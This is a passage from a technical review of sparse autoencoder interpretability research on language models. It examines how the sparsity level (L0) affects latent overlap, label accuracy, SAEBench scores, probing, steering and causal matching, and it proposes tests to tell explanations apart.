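| 270M | 0.398 | 0.421 | 0.419 | 0.463 | 0.471 |
| 1B | 0.415 | 0.456 | 0.391 | 0.470 | 0.488 |
| 4B | 0.367 | 0.466 | 0.378 | 0.432 | 0.438 |
| 12B | 0.376 | 0.461 | 0.357 | 0.409 | 0.441 |
| 27B | 0.385 | 0.439 | 0.359 | 0.444 | 0.397 |

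The large setting scores higher than the small one in all ten comparisons, by an average of 0.06. Each comparison uses the same model and width, and both settings are available at every layer. The medium setting is available at only some layers, which makes its best score likely to be lower, so comparing it with the other two would be unfair.

The higher scores may come from having more active latents rather than better ones. Two words with 15 active latents each can share between 0 and 15, so many pairs of words will have the same overlap. With 100 active latents, the overlap can distinguish finer degrees of similarity. To separate the two explanations, one could compute the overlap using a random subset of the denser dictionary, small enough that each word has as many active latents as in the sparser one.

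For each category, Bolik and colleagues ranked words by how much their active latents overlapped with those of the category name. Rankings from different layers usually agreed more for the denser SAEs. Again, this could be partly because larger sets of active latents are less affected by a few latents switching on or off. Neither the denser nor the sparser SAEs produced rankings that matched human judgements of which members of a category are most typical.

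### Automatic labels and a result that survives a change of L0

Karne's study provides evidence that some conclusions do not depend on L0. Karne tested whether automatically written labels for latents remain accurate when the same sentence appears in another language or script. Serbian is useful for this because people write it in both Latin and Cyrillic, and software can convert between them without changing the words.

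Karne first measured the overlap between the latents active at the end of each text, using 300 sentences, Gemma 3 27B and the Gemma Scope 2 SAEs with 16k latents and a small L0. The average Jaccard similarities were:

| What differs between the two texts | Average overlap |
|---|---|
| Script only (Serbian in Cyrillic and Latin letters) | 0.73 |
| Wording only (an English sentence and its paraphrase) | 0.63 |
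| Language only (Serbian and Russian, both in Cyrillic) | 0.50 |
| Script, language and wording (English and a Russian paraphrase) | 0.39 |
| Everything, including meaning (English and an unrelated Russian sentence) | 0.13 |

He then repeated the comparison with large-L0 SAEs of the same model and width. The active sets were larger and noisier, but the comparisons ranked in the same order and overlap changed from layer to layer in the same way.

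Two dictionaries can give the same overlap between a sentence and its paraphrase without containing the same latents. If an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase each activate 20 latents in one SAE and share 11, their overlap is 11/29, or 0.38. In another SAE, they could each activate 100 latents and share 55, which also gives an overlap of 0.38, even if none of the second SAE's latents has a counterpart in the first.

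Splitting can also leave the overlap unchanged. If one dictionary has a single "disease" latent and another has separate latents for infectious and chronic diseases, a sentence about measles and its translation would share a latent in both dictionaries. Mixed latents also count as shared if both texts activate them. Even random directions with a threshold would tend to produce overlapping sets of active latents for similar activations, so the order in the table could partly reflect similarity between the model's full activations. Running the same test on an SAE with random weights would show how much of the result depends on what the SAE has learned.

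Karne tested the labels themselves only on SAEs with a small L0. He selected latents whose labels described content and that fired on both an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase, then counted how often they failed to fire on other versions of the sentence. At layer 53, they missed 7.3% of English paraphrases, 25.6% of sentences in Serbian Latin and 34.6% in Serbian Cyrillic. The same pattern appeared in two smaller Gemma models and with labels from a second AI model.

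These miss rates plausibly depend on L0, since they measure a kind of recall and the first-letter latents had their lowest recall at low L0. Karne notes that a more general latent may fire in place of the missing one. Counting these replacements at both L0 settings would show whether L0 affects how often they occur.

The labels could also be incomplete because the latents mix features. In a manual check of 60 misses, Karne judged that 92% of the labels at least partly described the latent's strongest examples. But the labelled concept was at least partly present in only 58% of the sentences where the latent had failed to fire. In the other cases, the latent had fired on the English and Russian versions for some reason not covered by its label. Mixing caused by a low L0 would produce this result, but so would a poor label for a latent that represents only one feature.

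### Whether SAEs find basic units at all

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) question whether any SAE finds the canonical units of a model's representations, meaning a unique and complete set of features that cannot be broken down further. They tested whether an SAE's set of latents was complete and whether individual latents could be broken down, mainly by comparing SAEs of different widths.

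"Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis" tested whether a narrower SAE was complete by inserting latents from a wider one. Some could replace existing latents, while others improved the reconstruction when added, which means that the narrower SAE had missed something. The paper also tested whether latents could be broken down by training a second SAE, called a meta-SAE, on the decoder directions of the first. Many latents from the wide SAE were combinations of simpler parts, which often resembled latents in a narrower SAE.

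The finding about completeness has little bearing on L0, because a dictionary that is too narrow is incomplete at any sparsity. Each width could still have its own best L0. A similar test for L0 would insert latents from an SAE with a target L0 of 150 into an SAE of the same width with a target L0 of 10. The test would have to hold the number of active latents constant, because otherwise the reconstruction could improve simply because more latents were active.

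The finding about combinations is more relevant, because a low L0 can itself create them. Chanin and colleagues cite earlier work in which a meta-SAE split an "Einstein" latent into parts including "German", "physicist" and "starts with E". Absorption adds directions like "starts with E" to latents for specific words. Some latents may therefore split into parts because training combined features to keep fewer latents active, not because the model lacks basic units.

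Training meta-SAEs on released dictionaries of the same width but different L0 could test this. If absorption and mixing are responsible, fewer latents should decompose as L0 rises. If latents decompose equally often at every L0, the argument against canonical units is stronger. The result would still depend on the L0 chosen for the meta-SAE.

### Matching latents one to one

Chanin and colleagues, Bolik and colleagues, and Karne compare summary scores between SAEs, but none pairs each latent in one SAE with its counterpart at another L0. A researcher could do this with Gemma Scope 2's 64k SAEs, which have target L0s of 10, 50 and 150. They could pair latents by decoder direction, starting with Delisle and Tan's cutoff of 0.7, and use the share of latents that match between SAEs trained with different random seeds as a baseline.

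However, comparing decoder directions alone would miss most absorption. In the proof, the general latent's decoder direction is $f_1$ for every $\delta$, so it would match perfectly between dictionaries with different L0. The specific latent's direction changes, but even with complete absorption its cosine similarity with $f_2$ is $1/\sqrt{2} \approx 0.71$, just above the cutoff. The real "short" latent would change direction much less, since its similarity with the "starts with S" probe is only 0.12.

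The researcher would therefore also need to run both SAEs on the same text and compare when the paired latents fire. Suppose a latent in the SAE with a target of 10 has the same direction as one in the SAE with a target of 150 but fires on fewer tokens. If another latent at 10 supplies that direction on the tokens where the first doesn't fire, absorption is the likely cause. If several narrower latents at 10 together cover the tokens of one latent at 150, the concept has split. If a latent's direction at 10 is close to the sum of several latents' directions at 150, it may be a mixture.

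The denser SAE is not a reliable ground truth in these comparisons, because the first-letter latents produced more false positives as L0 rose. If a latent fires on more tokens at a target L0 of 150 than at 10, the sparser SAE may have missed the extra tokens, or the denser SAE may be firing on them incorrectly. Determining which SAE is wrong requires a concept with known labels, such as the first letter of a word.

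## Task scores at different sparsities

Researchers can also compare sparse and dense dictionaries on practical tasks, by measuring whether an SAE helps to detect a topic, remove a bias or change what a model writes. They don't need to know the model's features to do this. If one L0 were correct, we might expect SAEs near it to do best on most tasks.

### The SAEBench measures

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) compared seven SAE designs in *SAEBench*, at widths of 4k, 16k and 65k. They trained over 200 SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 8 of Pythia-160M, with L0 targets of 20, 40, 80, 160, 320 and 640. They used the same 500 million tokens in the same order for every SAE, which avoids one problem with comparing Gemma Scope SAEs.

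The benchmark's eight measures include absorption, which is lower at high L0, and three others that test reconstruction and individual latents. *Loss recovered* measures how well the language model still predicts the next token when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the model's activations. For *automated interpretability*, a language model describes a latent and then uses the description to predict which of 14 passages activate it. *Sparse probing* is the same kind of $k$-sparse probing as in the training sweeps, usually with a single latent.

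The other four measures test whether an SAE separates concepts well enough to change or remove one of them:

- *Spurious correlation removal* (SCR) starts with a classifier trained only on male professors and female nurses, which therefore relies partly on gender. Switching off the 20 latents most closely linked to gender should help it to recognise professions in a balanced sample.
- *Targeted probe perturbation* (TPP) switches off the latents for one class, such as dentists. The score is the loss of accuracy in the dentist classifier minus the average loss in the classifiers for other professions.
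- *RAVEL* copies some latent activations from "Tokyo" to "Paris". The model should then place Paris in Japan but still say that Parisians speak French.
- *Unlearning* sets 10 or 20 latents linked to dangerous biology to negative values whenever they fire. The model should lose that knowledge and keep the rest.

The table gives the L0 values that worked best for SAEs with 65k latents on Gemma 2 2B.

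| Measure | Best L0 | Differences between designs |
|---|---|---|
| Loss recovered | High | BatchTopK best below 100; most designs similar at 100–500 |
| Automated interpretability | Often low | None singled out |
| Sparse probing, one latent | Often moderate | ReLU SAEs above 200 scored best overall |
| SCR | Often moderate | Matryoshka best, mainly at 40–200 |
| TPP | Above 400 | Matryoshka best, mainly at 40–200 |
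| RAVEL | Above 400 | Matryoshka best, mainly at 40–200 |
| Unlearning | No trend named | ReLU comparable to the others |

Karvonen and colleagues conclude that no single L0 is best for every task and suggest 50–150 as a reasonable compromise. This range balances the measures they chose, so it is not an estimate of how many features are active in Gemma. The suggested range would be higher if the benchmark had more tests like RAVEL.

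### Why a score can change with L0

Karvonen and colleagues suggest that TPP and RAVEL scores are best at high L0 because a sparser SAE has to combine several concepts in fewer active latents. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso make essentially the same argument about mixing. However, both scores could rise with L0 for other reasons.

Poor reconstruction is one reason SAEs with low L0 score worse on RAVEL. For SCR and TPP, the benchmark usually adds back the part of the activation that the SAE failed to reconstruct, so only the chosen latents change. RAVEL omits this remainder because including it often lowered the score by about 0.02. The language model therefore receives only the SAE's reconstruction, which is less accurate at low L0. Adding the remainder back would not make the comparison fair either, because at low L0 the remainder may still contain the information that Paris is in France.

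RAVEL also learns which latents to copy. "Tokyo" and "Paris" together activate at most about 40 latents if each activates 20, but up to 1,280 if each activates 640. Having more latents to choose from could make it easier to change the country without changing the language, even if the individual latents are no more specific to one attribute.

TPP has more serious problems. In an audit of SAEBench, Chanin found that the score fell during training for every SAE tested when the test switched off 50 or more latents. On the synthetic benchmark with 16,384 known features, TPP with ten latents had a rank correlation of −0.03 with direction match and −0.69 with F1. F1 drops at high L0 in most designs, so a score that rose with L0 could produce the negative correlation with F1. TPP scores are highest at an L0 above 400, but these problems make that weak evidence that the features are better there.

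SAEs with correct features do not reliably score well on SCR either. Chanin built a perfect SAE for the synthetic data, with the 4,096 most common features as its decoder directions and their exact strengths as its activations. It scored lower on SCR than 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. Switching off 500 latents instead of ten changed the correlation between SCR score and direction match from 0.65 to −0.64.

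Automated interpretability may be biased in the other direction, towards low L0. Ten of its 14 test passages are random, and each passage is 128 tokens long. With 65,536 latents, the average latent fires on 0.03% of tokens at an L0 of 20 and on 1% at an L0 of 640. If firings were spread evenly, the average latent would fire at least once in about 4% of random passages at an L0 of 20 and in 71% at an L0 of 640. Real firings cluster, which reduces the difference. But if the test counts weak, incidental firings as activations, the judge's task is harder at high L0 even when the description is good.

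### Probing with 113 datasets

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) collected a wider range of probing tasks for *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, with 113 binary classification datasets on subjects from grammar to the locations of places in New York. They tested the Gemma Scope SAEs for layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B. For each dataset, they chose the $k$ latents whose average activations differed most between the two classes and trained a logistic regression classifier on those latents.

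Higher L0 produced better classifiers, while width made little difference. Most of the later experiments therefore used the SAE with the highest available L0 at each of three widths (16k, 131k and 1m). In SAEBench, by contrast, moderate L0 values often worked best for probing, and in Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's sweeps on two smaller models, probing was best at an L0 near 200.

Part of the difference may come from which tokens the classifier sees. Kantamneni and colleagues used only the last token of each text. At an L0 of 20, about 20 latents have to represent everything the model has stored at that token, so the relevant latent may be inactive. SAEBench averages each latent's activation over all tokens, which gives the relevant latent more chances to fire. In a test on 60 datasets, SAE classifiers that used only the last token beat classifiers trained on the full last-token activations on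 2.2% of the datasets. Using each latent's highest activation in the text raised this to 19.6%, but it fell to 8.7% when the SAE classifiers were compared with better classifiers that also used the whole text.

The comparison with full activations also limits what we can conclude about features from the trend. Kantamneni and colleagues added SAE classifiers to five standard methods and, for each dataset, used the method that did best on validation data. They ended up using the SAE classifier for 14 of the 113 datasets, and average performance fell slightly. If the original activations contain more usable information than any of the SAEs preserve, a higher L0 could help just by preserving more of it.

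The probing measure now in SAEBench uses the same 113 datasets. Chanin reports an average accuracy of 0.763 with one latent and 0.800 with five, using a Gemma Scope SAE with 65k latents at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. These newer results show how precisely the test can measure a difference, but they come from a single SAE, so they don't show how probing accuracy changes with L0.

Chanin also found that on synthetic data, probing scores track direction match more closely than F1 does. With four latents and a single known feature to detect, the correlations were 0.76 for probing and 0.46 for F1. A classifier can set its own threshold for each latent and ignore weak false alarms, so extra firings do little harm. This may help explain why, in Gemma 2 2B, probing scores were highest at an L0 of about 200, while the first-letter test, which penalised every false alarm, had its best F1 at 25–100.

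### Does a low L0 make steering worse?

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggested that latents from very sparse SAEs steer badly because each one adds several concepts at once. For a latent with decoder direction $v$, the steered activation is

$$x_{\text{steered}} = x + \alpha\,m\,v$$

Here $m$ is a typical large activation of the latent, such as its maximum, and $\alpha$ is the steering factor. Suppose a "dog" latent contains 0.3 units of "cat" for each unit of "dog". If steering adds "dog" at five times its normal strength, it also adds "cat" at 1.5 times the normal strength of "dog". Steering can therefore add a strong second concept even when the latent contains too little of it to affect ordinary reconstruction much.

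The first-letter experiments partly support this. Replacing one first letter with another worked best at an L0 of 75–150 in the early layers of Gemma 2 2B, rather than with the sparsest SAEs. But this range is below the value of about 200 that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso favour.

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, trained 90 SAEs with 16k latents, covering five designs at six L0 levels on each of three language models. They compared each SAE's automated interpretability score with its steering score, for which a language model rated steered text on its fluency and on how well it expressed the intended concept and followed instructions. Kendall's $\tau$ is the share of SAE pairs that the two scores rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders.

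| L0 | Kendall's $\tau$ | Pairs that agree, out of 105 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.54 | 81 |
| 80 | 0.35 | 71 |
| 160 | 0.18 | 62 |
| 320 | 0.18 | 62 |
| 520 | −0.22 | 41 |
| 820 | −0.05 | 50 |

Interpretability predicts steering fairly well at an L0 of 50 and not at all at 520 or 820. Only the result at 50 is statistically significant on its own. Each row compares SAEs with the same L0, so these figures do not show which L0 is best for steering. A row could have a high $\tau$ even if all its SAEs steered badly. Each row also combines three language models, so some of the agreement could come from differences between the models.

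Comparisons within one design are more relevant because they include all six L0 levels. Interpretability and steering were positively correlated in four of the five designs, with $\tau$ between 0.32 and 0.42. If sparser SAEs also tend to score higher on interpretability here, as they do in SAEBench, the correlation suggests that they steered at least as well as denser ones. That would count against the conjecture, but the argument is indirect, and these comparisons also combine the three models.

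The choice of latent has a large effect on steering. Without selection, average steering scores were between 0.133 and 0.171 on a scale from 0 to 2. Wang and colleagues then ranked latents by how much amplifying them changed the model's confidence in its likeliest next tokens. Steering with a selected subset raised the averages to between 0.289 and 0.399. They kept the subset that steered best for each SAE, which probably exaggerates the improvement. Even so, many latents in the original sample may have steered badly because they had little effect on the output, regardless of how pure they were.

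A direct test would be to steer toward the same concept with matching latents from SAEs of different L0 and measure how much other concepts appear in the text. If the conjecture is right, the sparser SAE's latent would introduce more of these other concepts when the intended concept is equally strong in both texts.

### Lower error against better coverage

Even one task can have two best sparsities. *Exploring Sparse Autoencoders in Text-Based Causal Confounding Adjustment* (Zhong, Keith and Field, 2026) used SAEs to estimate causal effects from data that includes text. For example, a researcher may want to know whether reading an article on a phone makes people more likely to share it. The article's topic may influence both which device people use and whether they share the article, so the researcher has to compare phone and computer readers of similar articles.

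Zhong and colleagues used real documents but simulated the treatment and the outcome, so they knew the true effect. They trained TopK SAEs with 128 latents on text embeddings (lists of numbers that summarise whole documents), then matched treated and untreated documents with similar latent activations. In an experiment with European Union laws, they set $k$ to 8, 16, 32 and 64. Sparser SAEs generally had a lower typical error and kept more documents after matching, but the confidence intervals from denser SAEs contained the true effect more often.

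This conflict can arise even if the latents are equally good at every sparsity. Suppose matching leaves a bias of $b$ and the estimate's standard error is also $b$. The typical error is $\sqrt{b^2 + b^2} \approx 1.41b$, and a 95% interval contains the true effect about 83% of the time. Keeping four times as many documents halves the standard error. The typical error then falls to about $1.12b$, but coverage drops to 48% because the interval is narrower and still centred on the wrong value.

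A similar trade-off appeared with $k$ fixed at 32. In a test on newsgroup posts with computers as the confounding topic, Zhong and colleagues matched either on all 128 latents or only on those that helped to predict the treatment. Matching on the smaller set kept 15.25% of treated documents instead of 0.29% and reduced error from 0.0485 to 0.0416, but coverage dropped from 91% to 65%. Both cases used the same SAE, so the difference came from how many latents were used for matching.

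These SAEs are much less sparse than those trained on a language model's internal activations. Between 6% and 50% of their latents are active on each document, compared with 0.6% in an SAE with 32,768 latents and an L0 of 200. The experiment therefore doesn't indicate the correct L0 for Gemma, but it shows that the best L0 for a task can depend on which error a researcher most wants to avoid.

### Noise, inactive latents and reconstruction

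Small differences between tasks may be noise. Chanin ran each test five times on the same Gemma Scope SAE, changing only the test's random seed. The last column shows how far apart two single-run scores must be for the difference to be statistically reliable.

| Test | Average score | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|
| Probing on 113 datasets, one latent | 0.763 | 0.004 |
| Original SAEBench probing, one latent | 0.722 | 0.035 |
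| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| RAVEL, combined score | 0.706 | 0.004 |
| SCR, ten latents | 0.174 | 0.031 |
| TPP, 50 latents | 0.094 | 0.083 |

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso reported layer 12 probing scores that ranged from about 0.78 to 0.84 as L0 changed. These are F1 scores rather than accuracies, but test noise of the size shown for the 113 datasets would not explain that range. TPP is so noisy that the smallest reliable difference is nearly as large as its average score.

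Scores also vary when an SAE is retrained with a different seed. Chanin trained four slightly different Matryoshka SAEs with three seeds each. On several tests, including the original probing test with one latent and SCR with ten, a different variant scored highest with each seed. Judging by its total number of SAEs, SAEBench has only about one for each combination of model, design, width and L0. It can show that an L0 of 400 generally scores better than 40, but a difference between 80 and 160 could easily come from the training seed.

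Changing L0 also changes other properties of an SAE, such as how many latents it uses. In the TopK SAEs of Chaudhry and colleagues, most latents never fired, and the number in use rose from about 16,000 at an L0 of 32 to 26,000 at 64 and 128. Scores on some tasks could therefore be better at a higher L0 only because more latents are in use. The automated interpretability test samples only latents that fire, so its scores would not reflect the unused ones.

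Reconstruction is harder to separate from L0, because it normally improves when an SAE uses more latents. One approach would be to train an SAE at an L0 of 200, raise its thresholds until its L0 is 50, and compare it with an SAE trained at 50. Both would then use the same number of latents, but they would have learned their directions at different L0s. If the first did better on a task despite a worse reconstruction, its directions would probably be better for that task.

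### Two explanations for the disagreement

One explanation is that no correct L0 exists, because a model's activations have several equally valid decompositions and each task benefits from a different one. The other is that the model has definite features, but some scores depend on something other than finding them, such as accurate reconstruction or a larger choice of latents.

The disagreement between tasks does not by itself favour the first explanation. Direction match and F1 can peak at different L0 values even in the synthetic benchmark, which has a definite set of features. A perfect SAE would get the highest possible score on both measures. The peaks differ because trained SAEs are imperfect, and changing L0 can improve their feature directions while making their feature detection worse.

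A test that ranks a perfect SAE below several flawed ones, as SCR does, should carry little weight in choosing L0. Probing is less flawed, since it can reveal badly damaged latents, but it may not distinguish good directions from nearly correct ones. With 16 latents, almost every trained SAE detected single features with over 99% accuracy, although direction match ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

Researchers could tell the two explanations apart by running the trustworthy tests on both synthetic data and a language model, using several training seeds and SAEs with similar numbers of working latents. If the best L0 varied about as much between tests in both settings, imperfect SAEs would be enough to explain the disagreement. If it varied far more in the language model, that would be evidence against a single correct L0, unless differences in reconstruction could explain the result.

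RAVEL and automated interpretability need real language, so they cannot run on the synthetic data. Kantamneni and colleagues suggest testing probes on models trained to play board games, where researchers know the true features. Training SAEs at several L0 values on such a model would show whether the best L0 for each task is also the one that best recovers those features.
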